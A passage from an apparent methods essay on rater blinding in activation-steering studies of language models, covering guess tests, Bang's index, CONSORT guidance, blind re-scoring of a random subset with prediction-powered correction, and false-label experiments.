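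*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026), which tests models that predict clinical trial results, contains a similar check. The researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a prompt with the treatment removed and asked it to guess the type of drug, how it works and an example. A judge then compared each guess with the true treatment and with the treatment from another, randomly chosen comparison. The random pairing shows how often a guess would match by chance, which matters when some drugs are much more common than others. For steering, the researcher can shuffle the true strengths among the replies many times to see how strongly they correlate with the same guesses by chance.

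They also ran a check that doesn't need a guesser. For treatments that appeared in both the training and the test data, they counted how often at least one of the blinded descriptions worded most like a test case involved the same drug. In a steering study, the researcher could check how often the replies worded most like R04 come from the same steering strength as R04. If they do so more often than chance predicts, the wording carries information about the strength, though that information could be the flattery itself.

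Because a model can make thousands of guesses, even a trivial leak can be statistically significant. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues show this with a study in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI system or a sonographer had made the first reading of a heart scan. With about 3,500 answers, Bang's indices were 0.07 and 0.09, and neither confidence interval included zero. The cardiologists did better than chance, but by too little to worry about much. The index's size and confidence interval are therefore more useful than a p-value.

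A fresh instance may also notice signs of steering that the judge missed, because it is told that the text was steered and asked to look for them. The judge may never have considered steering while scoring. A wrong guess isn't conclusive either, because a different prompt or a stronger model might succeed.

### When the flattery gives the answer away

The main objection to guess tests comes from clinical trials. By the end of a trial, patients usually know whether they feel better. Those who feel better may conclude that they received the real treatment, and they can be right even if the blinding worked. Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, write that guesses made at this stage can't be reliably separated from hunches about whether the treatment works.

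The twelve replies show how badly this can distort the test. Suppose the rater has no clue to the steering strength except the flattery, and guesses 0 for the three lowest-scoring replies, 2 for the next three, 4 for the next three and 6 for the top three. Six of the twelve guesses are right, compared with three expected by chance, and the rank correlation with the true levels is 0.80. By any of these measures the blinding has failed, yet the rater used only the behaviour being studied. The blinding will therefore look worse when the steering works better. In Diallo and colleagues' experiment, anyone who guessed the strength from how emotional a text seemed would have done well on five of the six emotions.

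Guesses can follow the quality of a text in the same way. *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026) had clinicians rate patient descriptions written by language models and say whether each seemed to be written by AI. They said yes for 14.7% of the descriptions produced with the full method, 50.8% of those produced without its psychological formulation, and 77.8% of those produced from a basic prompt. Bang's index would be −0.71, 0.02 and 0.56. The clinicians also rated the full-method descriptions more than a point higher than the basic ones on a three-point scale, so they may have largely been guessing "AI" when they thought a description was bad. The middle value may therefore not be evidence of blinding, even though it is close to the 0 expected under perfect blinding.

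It also doesn't help to compare the results of people who guessed correctly with those of people who didn't. *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?* reanalysed a trial of spinal manipulation for back pain. Wrong guesses in the placebo group balanced most of the correct guesses in the treated group, and the two Bang indices added up to 0.13 on a scale from −2 to 2. The treatment effect was much larger among unblinded patients, but the comparison would look the same whether knowing their treatment made them report less pain or having less pain led them to guess their treatment.

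For clinical trials, Petroff and colleagues recommend asking for guesses about who got which treatment soon after patients are assigned, before the treatment has had time to work. This partial remedy isn't available for text, because any flattery in a finished reply is already there when the rater first opens it.

### Finding clues other than flattery

Researchers can ask raters to explain their guesses, as patients were asked to do in *Dual‐Wavelength Laser Therapy for Painful Diabetic Peripheral Neuropathy* after a forced choice between "active" and "sham". "It praises the poet too much" suggests that a rater guessed from the behaviour, while "it repeats itself" suggests a leak. But people can be wrong about their reasons. Petroff and colleagues found that patients sometimes described a guess as based on definite information, and LLM judges often leave out what influenced them. Stated reasons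 therefore need checking. If several raters mention repetition, the researcher can remove the repetitive replies and see whether the remaining guesses are still accurate.

The control items provide a test that depends less on what raters say about themselves. Suppose a rater guesses "strong" for 12 of 60 unsteered replies (20%) and 33 of 60 replies steered in a random direction (55%). The flattery feature can't explain the difference, because nobody steered either set along that direction. If blind scores show that the two sets are equally flattering, the rater must be detecting the steering from something else, most likely damage to the text. Equal rates of "strong" guesses would be reassuring, provided that the random direction damages the text about as much as the flattery direction does.

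The researcher can also compare replies that are equally flattering. R06 and R04 both scored 3, but R06 came from level 2 and R04 from level 4. If raters guess a higher level for R04, and are also right about many other such pairs, they have a clue besides flattery. The flattery scores for this comparison should come from different raters, since a rater who suspected strong steering may already have raised R04's score.

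Finally, the researcher should collect the guesses before anyone knows the results. A rater who hears that flattery rose with steering strength can base a guess on that result, which they learned only after rating. CONSORT treats this as the central problem in trials, because patients and doctors often know the outcome before they answer.

These checks can show that raters could tell how strongly a reply was steered, and sometimes how they could tell, but not that this changed the scores. A rater may work out the strength only when asked, or know it and ignore it, as one of Chen's scorers seems to have ignored the marks. Beliefs about the strength can also affect scores when raters stay blind. A rater who wrongly thinks that R12 was strongly steered might add a point to its score, though Muñoz Laguna and colleagues note that beliefs unrelated to the true condition usually cause little bias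 in the estimated effect.

Petroff and colleagues' index is the most useful for judging how large the bias could be, because it limited the bias in the earlier calculation about clues. A rater with an index of 0.30 who adds 1.6 points to every reply that seems strongly steered would create a false difference of about half a point. The guess test supplies only the 0.30, so finding out how many points the rater adds requires comparing scores.

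### How CONSORT changed its advice

The CONSORT guidelines once included a request that researchers report how they had assessed the success of blinding. Schulz, Altman and Moher (2010), in *CONSORT 2010 Statement*, explain that the group removed this request because little empirical evidence supported the practice and because of theoretical doubts about the validity of such tests. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* keeps it out of the checklist but encourages anyone who runs a test to report the findings completely, along with the limitations.

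Unblinding is still a concern in the 2025 guidance, which recommends that researchers report any known failures of blinding and what they did to prevent them. It also suggests that assessments before a trial starts may help. These suit text particularly well, because a researcher can give a small pilot batch to people who won't be raters, ask them to guess the strengths and give reasons, and then fix the materials. The main study doesn't depend on how the researcher interprets those guesses, so the objection about real effects matters much less.

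Another checklist, *TIDieR-Placebo*, which covers placebo and sham treatments, does have an item on whether researchers measured blinding, how, and what they found. It adds that failing to demonstrate successful blinding doesn't make a trial invalid. Still, under both guidelines researchers should report any blinding test they ran, and neither guideline treats a bad result as proof of bias.

Few trials test whether their blinding worked. According to *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain*, an early review found that only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials reported such a test, and most of those tested only the patients. In studies of rated text, the people to test are the raters, because they score the outcome.

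### Guess tests in studies of language models

Some studies of language models have reported guess tests, but in these the raters guessed whether a person or a model wrote the text. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, had physicians compare diagnoses and treatment plans from an AI system called AMIE with those from doctors who had seen the same patients. AMIE tended to list more possible diagnoses, so the researchers cut both lists to the same length. They also had a language model put all the treatment plans into one format, and checked 270 of the outputs by hand to make sure the meaning had not changed.

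The physicians then guessed the source and were right in 59% of 98 cases (95% confidence interval 49% to 69%). This could be luck, but it is also compatible with a true accuracy of about two-thirds. Bang's index would be 0.18 if all the other answers were wrong guesses. The index would be higher if some of them were "don't know", so reports should give the number of "don't know" answers as well as the number of correct ones.

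*MedCaseAgent* (2026) showed 32 clinicians five pairs of case reports, each with one written by a model and one already published. It asked separately which report came from a model and which was better. The researchers measured blinding by counting the clinicians who identified the model's report in at most three of the five pairs. If all 32 guessed at random, the expected count would be 26. If each identified the model's report 60% of the time, it would still be about 21, so this measure could miss a modest loss of blinding.

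No published study appears to have asked raters to guess an activation level or steering strength. Gao and colleagues list what they hid from their annotators but don't mention a guess test. In Zeng and colleagues' study, three people reviewed each of 320 pairs of steered and unsteered outputs without knowing which was which, but they were asked only which output showed more of a concept. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), which removed models' names from its reviewers' files, acknowledges that a response can still reveal its model and that "blinding is not guaranteed". *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* found that 80 of 142 studies didn't say whether the evaluators were blinded.

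Adding a guess test to an existing design would often take only one more question. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, for example, a fresh instance could receive the three answers the judge sees (steered, unsteered and random-direction) without the concept's name and guess which came from the unsteered model. If it rarely mistook the random-direction answer for the unsteered one, something other than the concept would be revealing the steering.

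## Re-scoring when raters have already seen the activation levels

In many small studies, the person who sets the steering strength also scores the replies, and so knows it when rating. The same thing happens when a researcher asks an AI agent to run a whole experiment. The agent picks the strengths, generates the replies and rates them in one session, with every strength still in its context. (*SAEScientist-Bench* avoids this by using a separate judge.) Nobody can make these scores blind afterwards, but a rater who hasn't seen the strengths can score the same replies again.

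Before the second round, the researcher should freeze the old scores and decide which set will count as the main result. Otherwise the researcher may be tempted to report whichever slope looks better. In the cancer trial described in *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial*, radiologists re-read the scans without knowing the treatment, and the researchers used these readings to check the main result, not to replace it. The local doctors had information that the radiologists lacked, and could also declare that a cancer had progressed if the patient was generally deteriorating. Knowing the steering strength gives a rater no extra information that ought to count, so blind scores of the replies should replace the old ones as the main result.

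### Four ways to score the replies again

The best option is to use new raters who follow the usual blind procedure, since they have never seen the levels. The main drawback is the cost, but new raters may also use the scale differently. If they avoid scores above 7, the slope will fall even if the old scores were unbiased, so a gap between the old and new slopes isn't necessarily all due to bias.

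Some difference between the original scores and the new ones is normal even without bias. *Value of central review of RECIST v1.1 outcomes* found that central reviewers in another cancer trial disagreed with local doctors about 8 of 147 patients, and the estimated treatment effect hardly changed (hazard ratios of 0.39 and 0.40). The local doctors didn't know the treatment either, so the close agreement doesn't show how far unblinded scores can be trusted.

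Asking the same people to score again after a delay is easier, but it is the weakest option. A rater may forget that R07 came from strength 0 and still remember that the gushing replies came from strength 6. Uhlmann and colleagues mirrored or brightened their repeated fish videos so that raters would take them for new ones, but rewording a reply could change how flattering it is. Their results also suggest that returning raters add little consistency, since one rater's repeated scores agreed no better than different raters' scores (the intraclass correlation was 74% in both cases). *The Model Says Walk* (2026) discloses a milder form of the problem, in which the same 22 annotators served in three rounds and saw revised versions of 40 scenarios they had already rated. A delay does not help if the rater is an AI agent that still has the strengths in its context or notes.

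Steering strength can't bias a mechanical rule, such as a keyword count, but the rule's errors can still vary with the condition. Vo and colleagues counted mentions of owls, and found that 12 of 360 replies from later generations of their models expressed a preference for a different species. The owl count scores those replies as showing no preference. A comparison set of 960 replies, mostly from earlier models, contained no such replies.

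In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a rule that searched for phrases such as "I must decline" found refusals in 34.4% of 28,400 responses to harmless requests, while an LLM judge found them in 46.3%. The two agreed on 85.2% of responses, so about 13% were refusals only according to the judge, and about 1.5% only according to the rule. The judge may be wrong about some of them, but the phrase list probably misses many refusals with unusual wording. If steering changes how a model words its refusals, the phrase-based count will change even when the number of refusals doesn't. Someone who hasn't seen which responses came from which steering strength should write the list, because otherwise the list may just contain the words that were common at strength 6.

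An LLM judge in a fresh context is usually the cheapest way to re-score everything. It should see no filenames or project files, and every reply has to reach it the same way. In a small test with one document, Popov found that labelling it as Claude's work raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 3.56 to 4.25 when the filename was part of the prompt. The label made no difference when another Claude model passed the text on (5.57 and 5.58). It lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49 when the judge opened an uploaded file.

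If an agent ran the experiment, a fixed script should send the replies to the judge, because an agent that writes its own judging prompts could mention the activation levels. The researcher shouldn't choose the judge whose scores best match the old ones, since the match may come from a shared bias. Comparing the judge's scores with a few dozen blind human scores is a better test, and the human scores can also be used to correct the old ones.

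### Re-rating 60 replies out of 200

Suppose that a researcher has scored 200 replies while knowing their activation levels, and flattery rises by 0.50 points per unit of activation. Blind raters can afford to score only 60 of them, so the researcher draws 60 at random and compares the slopes:

| | All 200 replies | Random 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Scored with the levels known | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| Scored blind | unknown | 0.22 |

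On the same 60 replies, the slope is 0.54 − 0.22 = 0.32 higher when the rater knows the levels. This is the estimated bias, and subtracting it from the slope for all the replies gives the corrected slope:

$$0.50 - (0.54 - 0.22) = 0.18$$

The known-level scores suggest that the 60 replies happen to have a slightly steeper slope than the full set (0.54 against 0.50). The correction therefore lowers their blind slope by 0.04, from 0.22 to 0.18.

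The average correction is right even when the bias differs between replies, because a random sample contains roughly the same mix of replies as the full set. Such differences do occur. Popov found that labelling a document as a rival's work raised Sonnet's score by 0.77 on one document and lowered it by 0.11 on another.

A sample chosen for other reasons offers no such protection. According to *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (2026), statisticians have studied this kind of design since at least 1970, when Tenenbein combined a fallible classification of every item with an exact classification of some. In 1983, Begg and Greenes showed that choosing which items to check based on their first result causes bias unless the analysis allows for it. A researcher who sends only the suspicious-looking replies to blind raters makes this mistake, because the bias in those replies may be unusually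 large.

The researcher can still plan the sample. Drawing 15 replies at random from each of four levels guarantees that every level is represented. *Two-phase validation sampling via principal components to improve efficiency in multi-model estimation* (2025) notes that sampling patients with extreme outcomes is often more efficient than simple random sampling. For estimating a slope, the useful extremes are the lowest and highest activation levels. Drawing all 60 replies from levels 0 and 6 would make the blind slope's margin of error about a quarter smaller, but the researcher would have to assume that flattery and bias both change linearly between those levels.

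Re-scoring a small sample can look more reassuring than it should. In *Effects of pre-conditioning on behavior and physiology of horses*, the person who scored the videos knew the treatments. A second person scored 20 random videos, the results matched, and the paper concluded that the risk of bias was very low. It doesn't report whether the second person was blind to the treatments. If not, both could have had the same bias. In the flattery example, re-scoring 20 replies would give an estimate of the bias with a margin of error of about 0.19 per unit, or more than a point between levels 0 and 6.

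### How uncertain the corrected slope is

The corrected slope is less certain than the original because it depends on only 60 blind scores. For example, suppose the replies are spread evenly over levels 0, 2, 4 and 6, and scores vary around the line with a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose also that a reply's known-level and blind scores correlate at 0.8 among replies at the same level.

| Estimate | Slope | Approximate 95% interval |
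|---|---|---|
| 200 replies, levels known | 0.50 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 60 replies, blind scores only | 0.22 | 0.05 to 0.39 |
| 200 replies, corrected | 0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 |

The narrowest interval belongs to the biased estimate, and it excludes the corrected slope.

The correction isn't always better than using the blind scores alone. Let $w$ be the share of replies without a blind score, here 0.7, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two kinds of score. If both kinds vary equally, the variance of the corrected slope divided by that of the blind-only slope is

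$$1 + w - 2w\rho.$$

At a correlation of 0.8, this is 0.58, so the correction helps. At 0.5 it is exactly 1, and below 0.5 the old scores add more noise than information.

This method is closely related to prediction-powered inference, which combines a machine's predictions for many items with accurate measurements of a few. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) uses the accurate measurements to estimate how far the prediction errors shift a result, such as a regression slope, and adjusts for the shift. In the flattery example, the known-level scores replace the predictions. *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample* (2026) identifies prediction-powered inference with an estimator that survey statisticians published in 1976.

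*PPI++* (2023) deals with poor predictions by giving them a weight, $\lambda$:

$$0.22 + \lambda\,(0.50 - 0.54)$$

A weight of 1 gives the corrected slope of 0.18, and a weight of 0 ignores the old scores. Under the assumptions above, the best weight equals the correlation, 0.8, which gives an estimate of 0.19. With that weight, using the old scores should not make the estimate less precise.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give a rule of thumb for planning the number of blind scores. When there are far more predictions than accurate measurements, the number of measurements needed falls by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between the two. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce it by 64%. With only 140 other replies, the reduction is about 45%, so the 60 blind ratings give about as much precision as 109 would on their own. A researcher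 who doesn't know the correlation in advance can rate a first batch and then decide how many more to rate. *M-estimation under Two-Phase Multiwave Sampling with Applications to Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the usual formulas may then need adjusting, because the later samples depend on the earlier results.

All of this assumes the blind scores are free of the bias. *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates* (2026) points out that the more accurate measurements in such a design often still contain errors. Random errors only widen the interval, but blind raters who can infer the level from broken text may still have some of the bias. If a quarter of it remained in the blind scores, the full bias would be 0.43 instead of 0.32, and the real slope would be 0.07.

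### Showing raters the wrong level

A false-label experiment can also separate the bias from the real effect. The researcher gives the same 200 replies to three groups of raters. One group sees the real levels, another sees none, and the last sees levels that the researcher has shuffled among the replies. If the real slope is 0.18 and the bias is 0.32, the results should look like this:

| Level shown to the raters | How scores rise with the real level | How scores rise with the displayed level |
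|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.50 | 0.50, since the two levels are the same |
| None | 0.18 | no level displayed |
| Shuffled | 0.18 | 0.32 |

Only the last row contains both answers. The researcher should keep replies whose displayed level matches their real level by chance. Removing them would create a correlation of about −1/3 between the real and displayed levels, and the researcher would then have to separate the effects of the two in the analysis.

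The experiment may also show whether the raters without labels guessed the levels. Raters who see a number have less reason to guess the level from the text. If scores rose with the real level by 0.25 in the group without labels but by only 0.18 in the group with shuffled labels, guessing would be a plausible explanation for the difference, though not the only one.

Born describes an experiment from the early 1960s that used false labels to study expectations. Robert Rosenthal and his colleagues told students that their rats had been bred to be good or bad at laboratory tasks. The rats came from the same colony, but every group that believed it had "bright" rats got better results. The students also trained the rats, so their beliefs could have changed the rats' behaviour, whereas a rater's beliefs can't change finished text.

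No published study appears to have re-scored outputs after raters had seen the activation levels. The closest experiments used labels for who wrote a text. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small models judge pairs of summaries with true labels, inverted labels, uninformative labels or none. In another condition, the judges saw inverted labels first and the true ones afterwards. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdicts after this correction in 76% to 85% of cases. They did so in only 5% to 22% of cases when they had to write down their evidence before scoring and could not revise that evidence. The results for inverted labels are harder to interpret, because with the ordinary prompt true labels shifted the verdicts and inverted ones hardly did. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

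The rubric can also change the direction of the bias. When Chae and colleagues repeated their authorship experiment with research proposals, labelling a proposal as the judge's own raised its novelty score by 0.24 points on a ten-point scale but lowered its feasibility score by 0.12. Researchers therefore shouldn't use the bias measured in flattery scores to correct scores for another trait, such as honesty.

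LLM judges can re-score the outputs cheaply. Popov's 10,944 ratings of short documents cost about $36. Human raters cost more, and the researcher has to tell them afterwards that some of the levels they saw were false.

The person who set the levels can't take part in the experiment, because they already know the real levels. The experiment measures bias in similar raters, and the 60 blind scores can be used to correct that person's own results. An AI agent is easier to test, because a fresh copy of the same model can receive the replies with shuffled levels.

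### Can analysis repair lost blinding?

Monaghan and colleagues write that once bias has entered a clinical trial, no analytical technique can reliably correct it. The same is true of the 200 original scores, because analyzing them alone can't separate the real effect from the bias. The subset method works because it adds new blind measurements.

Clinical trials often can't solve this problem by re-scoring. Monaghan and colleagues consider patients and carers as well as assessors. A patient who knows their treatment may seek other care or leave the trial, and nobody can rerun those months with the patient unaware. A scan or a model's reply is preserved, so a new reader can assess it. The clinical warning therefore applies to reanalysing old scores, but it is too strong for scoring preserved text again.

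Re-scoring can't undo earlier decisions, even when the text has been preserved. If the researcher dropped unflattering replies from strength 6, blind raters' scores for the remaining replies will still rise too steeply with strength. The sample should come from everything the model generated, including the discarded replies, and if those no longer exist, this bias can't be measured. Re-scoring also can't correct the bias from prompts that the researcher chose because they invited praise. A rubric written to fit the high-level replies is easier to fix, since someone who hasn't seen those replies can write a new one before the second round.

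### Who knew what, and when

Readers can't judge a correction unless they know what each rater had seen, and even large clinical trials often omit this information. *Patient, Physician, and Assessor Blinding in Phase III Randomized Trials in Oncology* examined 237 cancer trials and found that 50 did not report whether local or central assessors judged the main outcome, or whether those assessors were blinded. Trials with a significant result were more likely to report these details.

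Lang and Stroup's table of who knew what can be adapted by adding when each person learned the levels and which results this affects. For the 200 replies, it might read:

| Person | What they knew, and when | Results affected |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, who also scored all 200 replies | Every level, before scoring | The slope of 0.50 and, through it, the corrected slope |
| Author of the rubric (the same researcher) | Had read 20 replies with their levels | All the slopes, including the blind one |
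| Two new raters, who scored the random 60 | The rubric and the topic, but no levels until they had submitted their scores | The blind slope of 0.22, the estimated bias and the corrected slope |
| Analyst | Levels and old scores, before choosing the correction | The corrected slope |

The paper should also report both sets of scores, how the researcher drew the sample, and any earlier re-scoring attempts. For an AI agent, checking the session log is more reliable than asking the agent, because the log shows which files it opened and whether it had seen the levels before it scored.

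*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) discloses that its only human rater was an author, who was blind to the LLM judge's scores but started from ratings that a language model had drafted. The drafts may have anchored the author's ratings, and the human check was less independent than it might seem.

A disclosure is most useful when it identifies which result is at risk. *Machine interpreting competitiveness* (2026) compares human interpreters with machines and acknowledges that experienced raters could probably recognise some machine output, especially when the original speech was unplanned. It concludes that the comparison between planned and unplanned speech is the least protected from rater bias, because stricter scoring of recognisable machine output could have widened the gap. A steering study might similarly report that raters could recognise the broken text at strength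 6, so the rise from strength 4 to 6 is less certain than the rise from 0 to 4.
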